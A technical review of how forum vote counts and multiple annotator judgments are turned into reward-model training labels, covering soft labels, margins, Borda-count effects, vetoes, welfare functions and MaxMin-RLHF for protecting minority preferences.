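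"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number. An answer that the questioner had accepted got one extra point, and an answer with a negative vote total got −1. The logarithm alone would not change which answers form pairs, but rounding removes differences that are small relative to the totals. Every total from 11 to 21 becomes 4, so answers with 14 and 15 votes tie and no longer form a pair. Answers with no votes and one vote still do, since they score 0 and 1.

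An extra point on this scale is equivalent to about a doubling of the votes. *WorldPM* (Wang et al.) instead counts the questioner's acceptance as one more upvote. If an accepted answer has 12 votes and an unaccepted one has 15, the accepted answer wins 5 to 4 on the first scale but loses 15 to 13 under the *WorldPM* rule.

A higher score may also just mean that more people saw the answer. To account for this, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta released in 2022, includes a pair of Reddit comments only if the later one has the higher score. The pairs come from 18 subreddits.

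Suppose 1,000 people see an early comment and give it an average of 0.04 net votes each, while 300 people see a later comment and give it an average of 0.1 each. The early comment leads by 40 points to 30, although readers liked it less. SHP leaves this pair out. If the later comment had reached 50 points, a larger audience could not explain its lead, because fewer people saw it.

The argument works only for positive scores. When most voters disapprove, extra votes lower the net score, so the later comment could score higher just because fewer people had seen it. Posting later also doesn't always mean fewer views, because a late comment can still reach the top of the page. Since the later comment is the preferred one in every pair, a reward model could learn to favor anything typical of late comments, such as responding to points others already made.

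Wang and colleagues drew two answers to a question at random and required only that their net scores differ. They did not use posting times, so some of their labels probably reflect which answer was posted first.

### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

To choose a source, Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The table shows how often the models picked the right reply on three tests. One uses visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. Another uses questions with checkable answers, and the third, RewardBench, covers conversation, reasoning and safety.

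| Training data | Chatbot Arena choices | Checkable answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Stack Exchange did best on all three, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its stricter quality control. Its votes may also be closer to what the tests measure, since Reddit users often reward a comment for being entertaining. Votes on mathematics answers worked about as well as votes from the whole network, even for predicting which reply people preferred in ordinary conversation.

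The researchers also cleaned the data by dropping pairs in which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench accuracy to 85.4% and the Stack Exchange model's to only 84.9%. Models trained on the dropped Stack Exchange pairs picked the right reply just 16% to 20% of the time on RewardBench, so they had learned nearly the opposite of the usual preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that such contradictions are genuine human preferences and that developers should keep them. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because training on pairs chosen for contradicting a good reward model would produce a model with the opposite preferences even if the votes were mistakes.

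The main experiment used models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, trained on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. On tests with deliberately flawed replies, such as ones with added factual errors, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. The largest model improved on all six tests with checkable answers, the middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.

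On tests of subjective preference, more training data did not help models of any size, and the loss sometimes rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. The judges in these tests were Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4, so the failure was not limited to one kind of judge.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to length. Early in training, the model correctly classified 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs then rose while accuracy on the others held steady, so the model came to rely less on length. Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4 still favored long replies. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the largest model beat the middle one in human-judged tests, but more training data still did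 not improve results.

Disagreement among the judges could also keep the loss from falling. If 60% of people prefer one reply, no model can correctly predict a random person's choice more than 60% of the time, and the average loss can't go below 0.67. This would explain a loss that levels off but not one that rises, which could come from overconfidence. On such a pair, a model that scores the more popular reply 2 points higher has an average loss of 0.93, even though it picks the right winner. Training on labels that record only the winner encourages these wide gaps.

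Votes were more useful for training a model before fine-tuning it on other pairs. A 72-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 correctly predicted 64.8% of Chatbot Arena choices, or 66.7% if it had first trained on the forum pairs. With about 800,000 fine-tuning pairs from another dataset, the gain shrank to 0.8 points. Adding the forum stage also raised the score of a policy trained with the reward model from 91.1 to 93.1 on the benchmark Arena Hard.

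### Hard labels, soft labels and margins

A hard label names one winner, and the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows.

A soft label is a probability q that reply 1 is preferred. If P is the model's own probability, the loss is

−q × log P − (1 − q) × log(1 − P).

The loss is lowest when P = q, so the target gap is log(q / (1 − q)). Widening the gap past this target increases the loss.

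A margin m keeps the single winner but subtracts m from the winner's score lead before the loss is calculated. A lead of 1 with a margin of 1 has the same loss as a tie without a margin. The developer gives larger margins to clearer wins, so the model has to score those replies further apart to reach the same loss.

Suppose ten people judge each of two pairs, and their votes split 10–0 on the first and 6–4 on the second. The table shows how strongly each kind of label pushes a pair's scores apart when they start equal (the slope of the loss), and the gap between the scores at which the loss is lowest. The soft labels include one imaginary vote for each side. The margins are 1 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second.

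| Label | Push, 10–0 | Push, 6–4 | Best gap, 10–0 | Best gap, 6–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.50 | no limit | no limit |
| Soft | 0.42 | 0.08 | 2.40 | 0.34 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.55 | no limit | no limit |

Margins and soft labels both distinguish clear wins from narrow ones, but only soft labels train the model to give contested pairs close scores. Margins add emphasis to the pairs people agree on, but a pair with a margin of 0 is still trained with an ordinary hard label, which makes the model overconfident about contested pairs.

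### Soft labels from vote counts

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, calculated soft labels from the scores of Reddit comments. If two comments have v₁ and v₂ votes, the label for the first is

q = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c),

which is a smoothed share under a Beta prior with c imaginary votes on each side. Their example is a thread about reducing the sugar in recipes, where four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. With c = 1:

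| Votes | Calculation | Soft label | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101:9 | 102/112 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 15:14 | 16/31 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 14:9 | 15/25 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Hard labels would treat all three pairs alike.

They used these labels in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO derives a reply's implied reward from the policy itself, as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. With hard labels, training can keep widening the gap between the two replies' implied rewards, moving the policy far from the starting model. Soft labels give that gap a finite target, so training stops widening it once the target is reached.

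A related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), already has a stopping point because it aims for the same gap of 1/(2β) on every pair. Cho and colleagues changed this target to (2q − 1)/(2β). With β = 0.1, the target falls from 5 to 4.1 for the 101:9 pair and to 0.16 for the 15:14 pair.

They trained two small models on SHP and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each one with its starting model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won on Reddit prompts and on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm collection. The second row uses a soft label of 0.7 for every pair.

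| Method | Pythia 2.8B: Reddit | Pythia 2.8B: AlpacaFarm | LLaMA 7B: Reddit | LLaMA 7B: AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | 52.9 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 32.7 |
| DPO, constant soft label | 50.6 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 52.1 |
| DPO, labels from votes | 53.4 | 57.1 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| IPO | 50.9 | 56.4 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| IPO, labels from votes | 54.8 | 56.5 | 49.6 | 51.7 |

The standard errors are around 1.5 to 2.3 points, so most of the differences on Pythia could be chance. On LLaMA, the AlpacaFarm result rose from 32.7% with ordinary DPO, which had made the model much worse than it was at the start, to 55.4% with vote-based labels. Most of that gain came from softening the labels, since a constant soft label, which uses no vote counts, recovered 19 of the 23 points. The Pythia results are better evidence that the counts themselves helped, because there the constant label did worse than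 hard labels and the vote-based labels did not.

The standard errors also leave out differences between training runs, which may be large. Cho and colleagues varied c on Pythia and got AlpacaFarm win rates of 49.1% at c = 0.3, 57.1% at c = 1, 53.1% at c = 10 and 48.3% at c = 30. Lowering c from 1 to 0.3 barely changes the labels. The label for a 3:1 pair rises from 0.67 to 0.72, and the label for a 15:14 pair hardly changes. Such small changes seem unlikely to lower the win rate by eight points unless repeating the same run could also shift it by several. The main results use c = 1, the best of the values tried on that same test, so they are probably slightly too high.

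The method seems to change what the policy learns from. In SHP, comments that won by a wide margin were longer than narrow winners, and the vote-based policies wrote longer replies. In a second dataset, which used GPT-4 scores instead of votes, clear winners were shorter and the vote-based policies wrote shorter replies, with those from vote-based DPO about half as long as those from ordinary DPO.

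### Two net scores are not one election

Each person voted on whichever comments they read and could approve of both, but the formula treats 101:9 as though 110 people had chosen between two comments and 101 had picked the first. SHP's scores are also net scores with one point added, so they don't show how many people voted.

If replies B and D were comments on one post, their SHP scores would be 81 and 801, and D's soft label would be 802/884, or 0.91. That is as decisive as the label for the 101:9 pair, even though both replies have 90% approval and D leads only because ten times as many people voted on it. Reply C would score 1, the same as a comment nobody had voted on.

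SHP's timing rule makes it more credible that the winner really was the better-liked comment, but it doesn't turn a ratio of net scores into a probability. A better estimate would start from the approval shares. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares for two replies, and suppose that approving of one has no bearing on whether a person approves of the other. Among people who approve of exactly one, the fraction who favor the first is

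p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)].

This gives 0.5 for D against B and 0.9 for D against C. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same values if each reply's score is log(p / (1 − p)). The assumption of independence is doubtful, since people who like one long technical answer may well like another. The formula also needs separate counts of approvals and disapprovals. Still, it does not favor a reply just because more people voted on it.

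### Why the size of the vote gap may not matter

Wang and colleagues tested the size of the gap in another way. They sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference between the two net scores and trained a separate model on each group, with hard labels throughout:

| Difference in net score | Chatbot Arena choices | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1% | 59.4% | 79.9% | 75.2% |
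| 3–5 | 62.6% | 59.5% | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| 6–10 | 62.3% | 59.3% | 85.5% | 73.2% |
| 11 or more | 62.5% | 60.5% | 85.2% | 71.1% |

They concluded that the gap made no significant difference. Reward models trained on the smallest gaps scored about five points lower on RewardBench but highest on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices errors and ignores style. The results show no overall trend in favor of large gaps.

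This result and that of *VPO* can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher. If voters' labels are right 60% of the time on close pairs and 80% of the time on clear ones, a model with enough examples of either kind learns the same order, and only the gaps between its scores differ. Wang and colleagues measured the order, while Cho and colleagues trained policies, where the size of the gaps affects how far the policy moves.

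The two papers also measure closeness differently. One groups pairs by the difference in votes, and its smallest group, a difference of one or two, includes both 2:0 and 15:14. Cho and colleagues' formula gives these pairs soft labels of 0.75 and 0.52. Since most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes, many pairs in the smallest group would count as fairly clear wins under that formula.

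A direct test would shuffle the same soft labels among the pairs. If the policy did equally well, the benefit would come from softening and the vote counts would be irrelevant. Yuan and colleagues used a similar control in their work on imitation. Weighting answers by popularity made their models worse at predicting new human answers than weighting them equally did. Randomly reassigning the same weights did at least as much harm, so the harm came from weighting answers unevenly, regardless of which answers got more weight.

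Giving clear pairs more weight did help in other work. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on some of the human labels and used it to label the remaining pairs. They weighted each pair by 2 × (P − 0.5), where P is the probability the small model gave to its chosen reply. With 30% of the human labels, this produced a better policy than ordinary DPO with all of them.

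They measure clarity by how easily a model can predict the winner from the text, though, and a pair with a one-vote gap may be very easy to predict. They also evaluated the policies with another reward model, and the pairs that are easy for the small model may also be easy for that one.

Dropping unclear pairs is riskier. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The set with the lowest annotator agreement produced the least accurate model, but the most accurate model came from a set with mixed levels of agreement rather than the one with the highest agreement.

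### Estimating a split from few judgments

Most comparison datasets have one judgment per pair, so there is no split to turn into a soft label or margin. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, generated the missing judgments. They had the language model Llama 3 judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and set the margin to

m = |votes for one reply − 5| / 5.

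A 10–0 vote split gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 split 0.6 and a 5–5 split 0. A small reward model was trained with these margins and compared with an existing one trained on the same pairs without them.

The test set had 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how ten people would divide on each pair, and the researchers correlated the model's predictions with the average estimate. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts had more than one good answer, and stayed at 0.80 on the 44 whose prompts had a single correct answer. It rose most, from 0.38 to 0.49, on two datasets that the model had not trained on.

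These are modest gains on a small test. A correlation of 0.57 from 106 examples has a standard error of about 0.065, although comparing two models on the same examples is somewhat more precise than that. The "votes" in the test are guesses about other people, and those in the training data come from random variation in one model's answers. Language models had trouble telling contested pairs from settled ones in the *Diverging Preferences* experiments, so Llama's ten answers may reflect its own uncertainty more than disagreement in any population. The experiment suggests that margins can help, but not how much real votes would add.

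Developers who collect several human judgments usually average them. Kagrecha and colleagues investigated whether a more sophisticated method could get the same accuracy from fewer people. They had 39 Thai crowdworkers answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used some workers' answers to predict how a separate group would answer, with either a smoothed average or a neural network trained on earlier questions.

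The benefit was larger on finer scales. With the answers reduced to yes or no, the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18. With five points it needed about 10, or 44% fewer, and with eleven points 54% fewer. On a fine scale the network can learn, for example, that one worker is always harsh, and treat a mild complaint from her as a good sign. An average of yes-or-no answers already captures nearly all the information in them, so for thumbs up and thumbs down, a smoothed share may be about as good as a more elaborate method.

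Reward-model training usually ignores the strength of a preference, so three slight preferences for reply 1 and one strong preference for reply 2 count as 75% for reply 1. Kagrecha and colleagues estimated the effect of ignoring strength by comparing how well averaging and a network predict that percentage. The network needed 29% fewer people than averaging when it could use five-point answers. It also needs extra answers for training, so in their example of 10,000 items it reduces the total number of ratings by 20%, from 200,000 to 160,000.

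The test used one survey, in which the same people answered every question, and did not include training a reward model. The method also requires a record of who gave each rating, so it can't use anonymous vote totals.

### When individual choices reverse the majority

Keeping every judgment as its own training example has a less obvious effect on the ranking. Suppose there are three replies to a prompt. Of the people judging them, 55% rank them X, Y, Z and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. The head-to-head results are:

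| Comparison | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 55% | 45% |
| X against Z | 55% | 45% |
| Y against Z | 100% | 0% |

X beats both Y and Z, so a reward model trained on majority labels ranks X first, Y second and Z third. But one trained on the individual choices ranks Y first.

The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry fit balances its errors. Raising X's score lowers the loss as long as X's predicted wins fall short of its actual ones. At the best fit, each reply's average predicted win rate against the others therefore equals its actual average. A reply with a higher score also has a higher predicted average, so the scores must follow the order of the actual averages:

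- X: (55% + 55%) / 2 = 55%
- Y: (45% + 100%) / 2 = 72.5%
- Z: (45% + 0%) / 2 = 22.5%

This average is the Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fit always ranks replies by Borda count when people's choices depend on what they call hidden context, which is information the reward model isn't given, such as who is judging.

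In the example, if X's score is set to 0, Y scores about 0.53 and Z about −0.99. The model then predicts that 63% of people prefer Y to X, when only 45% do. One score per reply cannot reproduce all three results, and Y's unanimous win over Z raises Y's score above X's.

If we remove Z, X beats Y with 55%. The order of two replies thus depends on whether a third is in the data. Adding near-copies of Z would help Y, because Y would beat each copy unanimously and X would beat it only narrowly. A developer who fills a dataset with weak replies of one kind could change the winner without collecting any new opinions about X and Y.

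Y is still a defensible choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% rank X last, so Y is the safer compromise. Majority labels record each 55–45 result as a plain win, which hides that X is more polarizing. Keeping individual judgments adds detail, but it can also change which reply wins, which a developer may not expect.

These averages can also reward dishonesty. If the 55% who favor X claimed to rank the replies X, Z, Y, the averages would be 55% for X, 50% for Z and 45% for Y, and X would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way.

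The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give every reply its own score, and equally frequent comparisons between all pairs. Many datasets have only two replies per prompt, so the Borda winner is the majority's choice. Reversals could still arise because the network gives similar replies similar scores, so comparisons on one prompt affect scores on another. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

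Borda counts also don't reflect how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users rate the grant information 2 out of 10 and some other advice 3, while the remaining 20%, who need the money, rate them 10 and 3. Users choose the other advice 80% of the time, so the reward model scores it higher. A model trained by least squares on the ratings would instead score each option at its average rating, 3.6 for the grant and 3.0 for the other advice, and so rank the grant first.

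## Giving weight to minority objections

Suppose C's thousand voters belong to two groups of 500. Everyone in one group might approve and everyone in the other disapprove, or each group might split 250/250. C has 500 approvals and 500 disapprovals either way, so any formula based only on U and D must give it the same score. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about approval scores, which can't distinguish scattered disapproval from the shared objection of a cohesive minority.

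The same problem affects B and D. Suppose 12% of the voters on each reply belong to a minority:

| Reply | Majority votes | Minority votes | Majority's approval share | Minority's approval share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 79/9 | 11/1 | 90% | 92% |
| D | 880/0 | 20/100 | 100% | 17% |

Replies B and D both have 90% approval overall, but most of the minority objects to D and hardly any of the minority objects to B. Their vote totals differ only because ten times as many people voted on D. Protecting the minority therefore requires more information, such as each voter's group or how voters rank the alternatives.

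### Weighting disapproval more heavily

A developer who worries about objections might simply count each disapproval k times:

score = U − kD.

With k = 3, B scores 60, D scores 600 and C scores −1,000. B and D both reach 0 at k = 9 and turn negative above it. Dividing each score by the number of votes gives B and D the same score at every k, because the result then depends only on the approval share.

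The extra weight is reasonable if a typical disapproval expresses stronger feeling than a typical approval. But it applies equally to B's scattered objectors and D's concentrated ones, so it makes the reward more cautious without protecting any group.

### Vetoes

A veto rejects a reply when enough people object. If the threshold is 10% of all voters, B and D both fail. A threshold within each group can separate them, for example by rejecting any reply that more than half of a group disapproves of. B then passes, with 10% disapproval in one group and 8% in the other, while D fails because 83% of the minority disapproves. C fails if its groups are opposed but passes if they are mixed.

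A veto is a yes or no, so the developer still has to turn it into a reward. One option is to give rejected replies 0 and the others their approval share. A few more disapprovals in a small group can then lower a reward from 0.9 to 0. The policy also gets no extra reward for making a rejected reply slightly less objectionable.

Other vetoes don't require a list of groups. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core, in which any coalition of voters can block a share of the candidates roughly equal to its share of the electorate. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) explains that only the coalition's size matters, not its membership. If there is one more candidate than there are voters, any k voters can block exactly k candidates.

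Moulin's rule uses rankings alone, which can go badly wrong when people also report what they find acceptable. Dong and colleagues give an example in which almost everyone approves of almost every candidate, but the only one to survive has no approvals at all. In their version, a coalition can block a reply only if every member disapproves of it and

share of replies that all members prefer to it > 1 − members / voters.

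Suppose D is one of ten candidate replies and its 100 objectors all rank it last. They all prefer the other nine, which are 0.9 of the candidates. To block D, that share must exceed the threshold of 1 − 100/1,000, which is also 0.9, so they just fail to block it.

Dong and colleagues also propose an approval-weighted version that divides the number of members by the number of people who approve of the reply, rather than by the number of voters. D's threshold falls to 1 − 100/900, or 0.89, and its objectors can now block it. B's threshold is the same, but its ten objectors would all have to rank it last, which is less likely if they dislike it for different reasons. C is much easier to block, because 451 of its 500 objectors need to agree on only one better reply.

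The approval-weighted version also guarantees that at least half the voters approve of each accepted reply. Doubling every coalition's blocking power would be a simpler way to guarantee this, but it would let 10% of voters block 20% of the candidates, compared with 11% under the approval-weighted version.

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on 319 sets of four AI replies to ethical prompts. Annotators had ranked the replies and could flag any as unacceptable. Accepting every reply with majority approval let through at least one that a coalition should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 cases. The proportional version prevented this but accepted a reply without majority approval in 52 cases. The approval-weighted version avoided both failures, as its design guarantees. With only four replies, a coalition needs more than a quarter of the voters to block anything under the proportional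 version, so the test provides little evidence about smaller minorities.

A developer could also build a graded reward from these vetoes. Dong and colleagues calculate how far everyone's blocking power could grow before some coalition blocked a given reply. A reply that stays unblocked after a large increase has few concentrated objections. The measure is infinite for a reply with unanimous approval, so a reward based on it would need a cap.

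### From the average to the worst-off group

A simpler method, the lowest group share, scores a reply by its approval share in the group that likes it least. This gives B 0.90 and D 0.17. C gets 0.50 if its groups are mixed and 0 if they are opposed.

Economists have a family of formulas, called social welfare functions, that run from the average to this minimum. If u is the benefit to each person or group, the isoelastic family is

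welfare = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The parameter α sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people who are worse off. At α = 0, the formula is the plain average. As α approaches 1, it becomes the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the minimum.

Applying the formula to individual votes doesn't help. If an approval is worth 1 and a disapproval 0, the result for α below 1 is the approval share raised to the power 1/(1−α), which ranks replies exactly as the approval share does. For α of 1 or more, a single disapproval reduces the score to 0. The formula can protect a minority only if u is something finer than a single vote, such as a group's approval share. The table uses group shares, weighted by group size:

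| Rule | B | C, groups mixed | C, groups opposed | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Harmonic mean (α = 2) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Lowest group share | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Approval share with group veto | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Using the lowest group's approval share as the reward puts D far below C when opinion on C is mixed within each group, although D pleases 900 people and C pleases 500. That might be right if D insults or endangers the minority, but it is hard to defend if the minority just prefers shorter answers. Using the geometric or harmonic mean of the group shares lowers D's reward without putting it below C.

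Giving both groups equal weight lowers D's average from 0.90 to 0.58, because each minority voter then counts as much as about seven majority voters. A developer can also give a group's judgments extra weight when fitting the reward model.

### Writing statements that divided groups accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used welfare functions to choose among statements generated by a language model. They asked small groups of people in the United Kingdom to write opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter model generated 16 candidate consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, given that person's own opinion. A welfare function combined the predictions into one score per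 statement, and the group rated the highest-scoring statement on a seven-point scale.

The main version used the average. People preferred its statements to those of an untrained model with suitable prompts more than 70% of the time. About half the questions initially divided the group. On those questions, 66% of the statements were less divisive than the original proposal, and in 41% of cases everybody at least somewhat agreed with one of the statements. Without the selection step, the same model achieved this in 32% of cases.

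The statements also reflected the particular people in the group. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person rated their agreement about half a point lower than the people whose opinions the model had seen. Ratings of the statements' quality hardly changed, so the difference in agreement was not just due to better writing.

In a separate experiment, however, Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the average, the geometric mean and the minimum, and found that the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. The only clear difference was that statements chosen by the average scored higher on the minimum than those chosen to maximize the minimum. They suggest that the average already favored statements that dissenters could accept. All 16 candidates came from a model trained to write consensus statements, so few of them may have been like D.

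The reward model may also have contributed. It learned from each person's comparisons between statements, so the zero point of each person's scores was arbitrary. Adding a constant to one person's scores doesn't change which statement has the highest average, but it can change who appears to be worst off. Bakker and colleagues assumed that scores were comparable between people, and the minimum depends on this assumption much more than the average does.

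### Training for the worst-off group

Bakker and colleagues selected among finished statements, whereas *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy itself to serve the worst-off group. A single reward model fails to do this because it averages everyone's judgments, so groups that supply more data have more influence. If ten-elevenths of the judgments come from people who prefer reply A 90% of the time, and the rest from people who prefer it 10% of the time, the model learns an 83% probability that A is preferred. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the resulting error for a group has a lower bound that grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

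In an experiment where GPT-4 played annotators with two conflicting sets of preferences, they changed the ratio of the two groups in the training data and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

At a 10:1 ratio, the model's scores conflicted with the minority's preferences more often than they matched them. A policy trained on those scores would therefore tend to move away from what the minority wanted.

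MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group, sorting annotators into groups by their choices if necessary. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. The objective is

maximize [lowest group average reward − β × distance from the starting model].

MaxMin-RLHF raises the lowest group average across replies, which is different from giving each reply its lowest group score. Suppose a policy alternates between a reply that only group 1 likes and one that only group 2 likes. Each group approves half the time, so the lowest group average is 0.5, but the lowest group score for every reply is 0. MaxMin-RLHF therefore prevents the policy from neglecting a group overall, but still allows individual replies that a group strongly dislikes.

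Chakraborty and colleagues compared the trained policies with their starting model, the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. On one pair of groups, the MaxMin policy won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's preferences and 60.0% by the minority's. A policy trained with a single reward model on 10:1 data won 55.1% and 45.1%. But the MaxMin run seems to have used equal numbers of users from both groups, so the fairer comparison is with the single-reward policy trained on balanced data, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so MaxMin's remaining advantage could be due to chance.

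Each group's reward model also has its own arbitrary zero point, which can affect which group counts as the worst off. Measuring each group's reward relative to its reward under the starting model would solve this, though differences in scale would remain.

A small group also provides little data for its own reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority badly in a movie-review task unless the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Their alternative learns common features from everybody's judgments and only the weights on those features separately for each group. They tested it on movie reviews and school mathematics problems, with artificial groups that wanted partly the same things. The table gives the minority's average score:

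| Minority's share of data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: shared features | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | n/a | n/a | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, MaxMin did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, presumably because the minority then had enough data for its own model. Both methods scored well below policies trained on the groups' true scores, which reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.42 on mathematics. The groups were designed to share an interest, such as brevity in the reviews, so the method may help less when a minority has little in common with the majority.

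Giving each group different replies avoids some of the conflict. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tested this with ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. For each group, the researchers divided the satisfaction it would get from its best fixed mix of coffees by the satisfaction it actually got, so 1 is as good as that mix and higher is worse. The worst-off group averaged 1.28 when a standard method chose one mix to suit the whole population, and 1.08 when the mix could depend on which groups a person belonged to. Serving all four coffees equally often gave 1.12, which was also better than the standard method.

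The method gives the same reply different rewards for different groups, rather than a single reward, and it requires knowing which groups a user belongs to when answering. It is better suited to personal preferences, such as those about coffee or the length of an answer, than to replies that harm people who never see them.

### Who defines the groups

The lowest group share depends on how the developer divides the voters. If D's 100 objectors belong to a religious minority but the developer groups voters by age, every age group might show 90% approval, and D would score 0.90 instead of 0.17. A developer who searches the votes for unhappy groups will always find one, because the people who disapproved of D are themselves a group with an approval share of 0.

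Choosing the groups before looking at the votes prevents that kind of search, but it doesn't determine which groups matter. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call the choice of grouping variables a subjective judgment that measurement can't settle. Brodkey and colleagues make the choice less restrictive by allowing groups to overlap, so a person can count as young, a parent and an expert at once. The data they need grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest one. If the smallest group has 1% of users, they need about ten times as many comparisons in total as they would if it had 10%.

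Inferring groups from people's ratings avoids choosing labels, but the inferred groups can be wrong. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation in which the inferred groups only partly matched the true ones, scoring 0.44 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Veto cores also avoid labels, since any set of voters who object together can form a coalition, but they need fairly complete rankings, which thumbs up and down don't provide.

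### Whether a small group can block everything

If a reply must reach a fixed approval threshold in every group, a small group can block every reply by disapproving of them all. Using the lowest group's approval share as the reward has a similar weakness. If only 5% of one group approves of each reply, no reply scores above 0.05, and the other groups' opinions hardly matter.

Comparing each group's approval with its own usual level helps when a group is simply hard to please. If its approval rises from the usual 5% to 15% on one reply, that reply is unusually good by the group's standards. Cheng and colleagues made the same adjustment for news sites whose readers vote differently.

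Under a proportional veto, a group with 10% of the voters can block at most about 10% of the candidates, so it has to save its objections for what it dislikes most. Moulin proved that no rule can give every group more blocking power than this and still always leave at least one candidate. The approval-weighted version gives groups slightly more, so it can reject every reply, for example when none has majority approval. A site could then show nothing, but a training procedure that compares replies still needs to rank the rejected ones.

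The developer can also choose how much weight to give minority objections. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a related voting rule whose parameter k sets the balance between majority power and minority protection. At k = 1, the number of vetoes needed to eliminate a candidate is proportional to the number of voters who rank it first, which favors the majority. When k equals the number of candidates, the rule becomes Moulin's proportional rule.

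### Informed and hostile objections

A disapproval may come from a pharmacist who has noticed a dangerous dose or from someone who wants to bury accurate information. The two votes look the same, so rules that give more weight to minority objections give both people more influence.

Suppose ten new accounts claim to belong to B's minority and disapprove of B. B's overall approval share falls from 0.90 to 0.82, but the minority's share falls from 0.92 to 0.50. Any reward based on the lowest group's approval also falls sharply. Small groups are the easiest to manipulate this way because each vote moves their share the most. A developer who uses such a reward needs some way to verify group membership.

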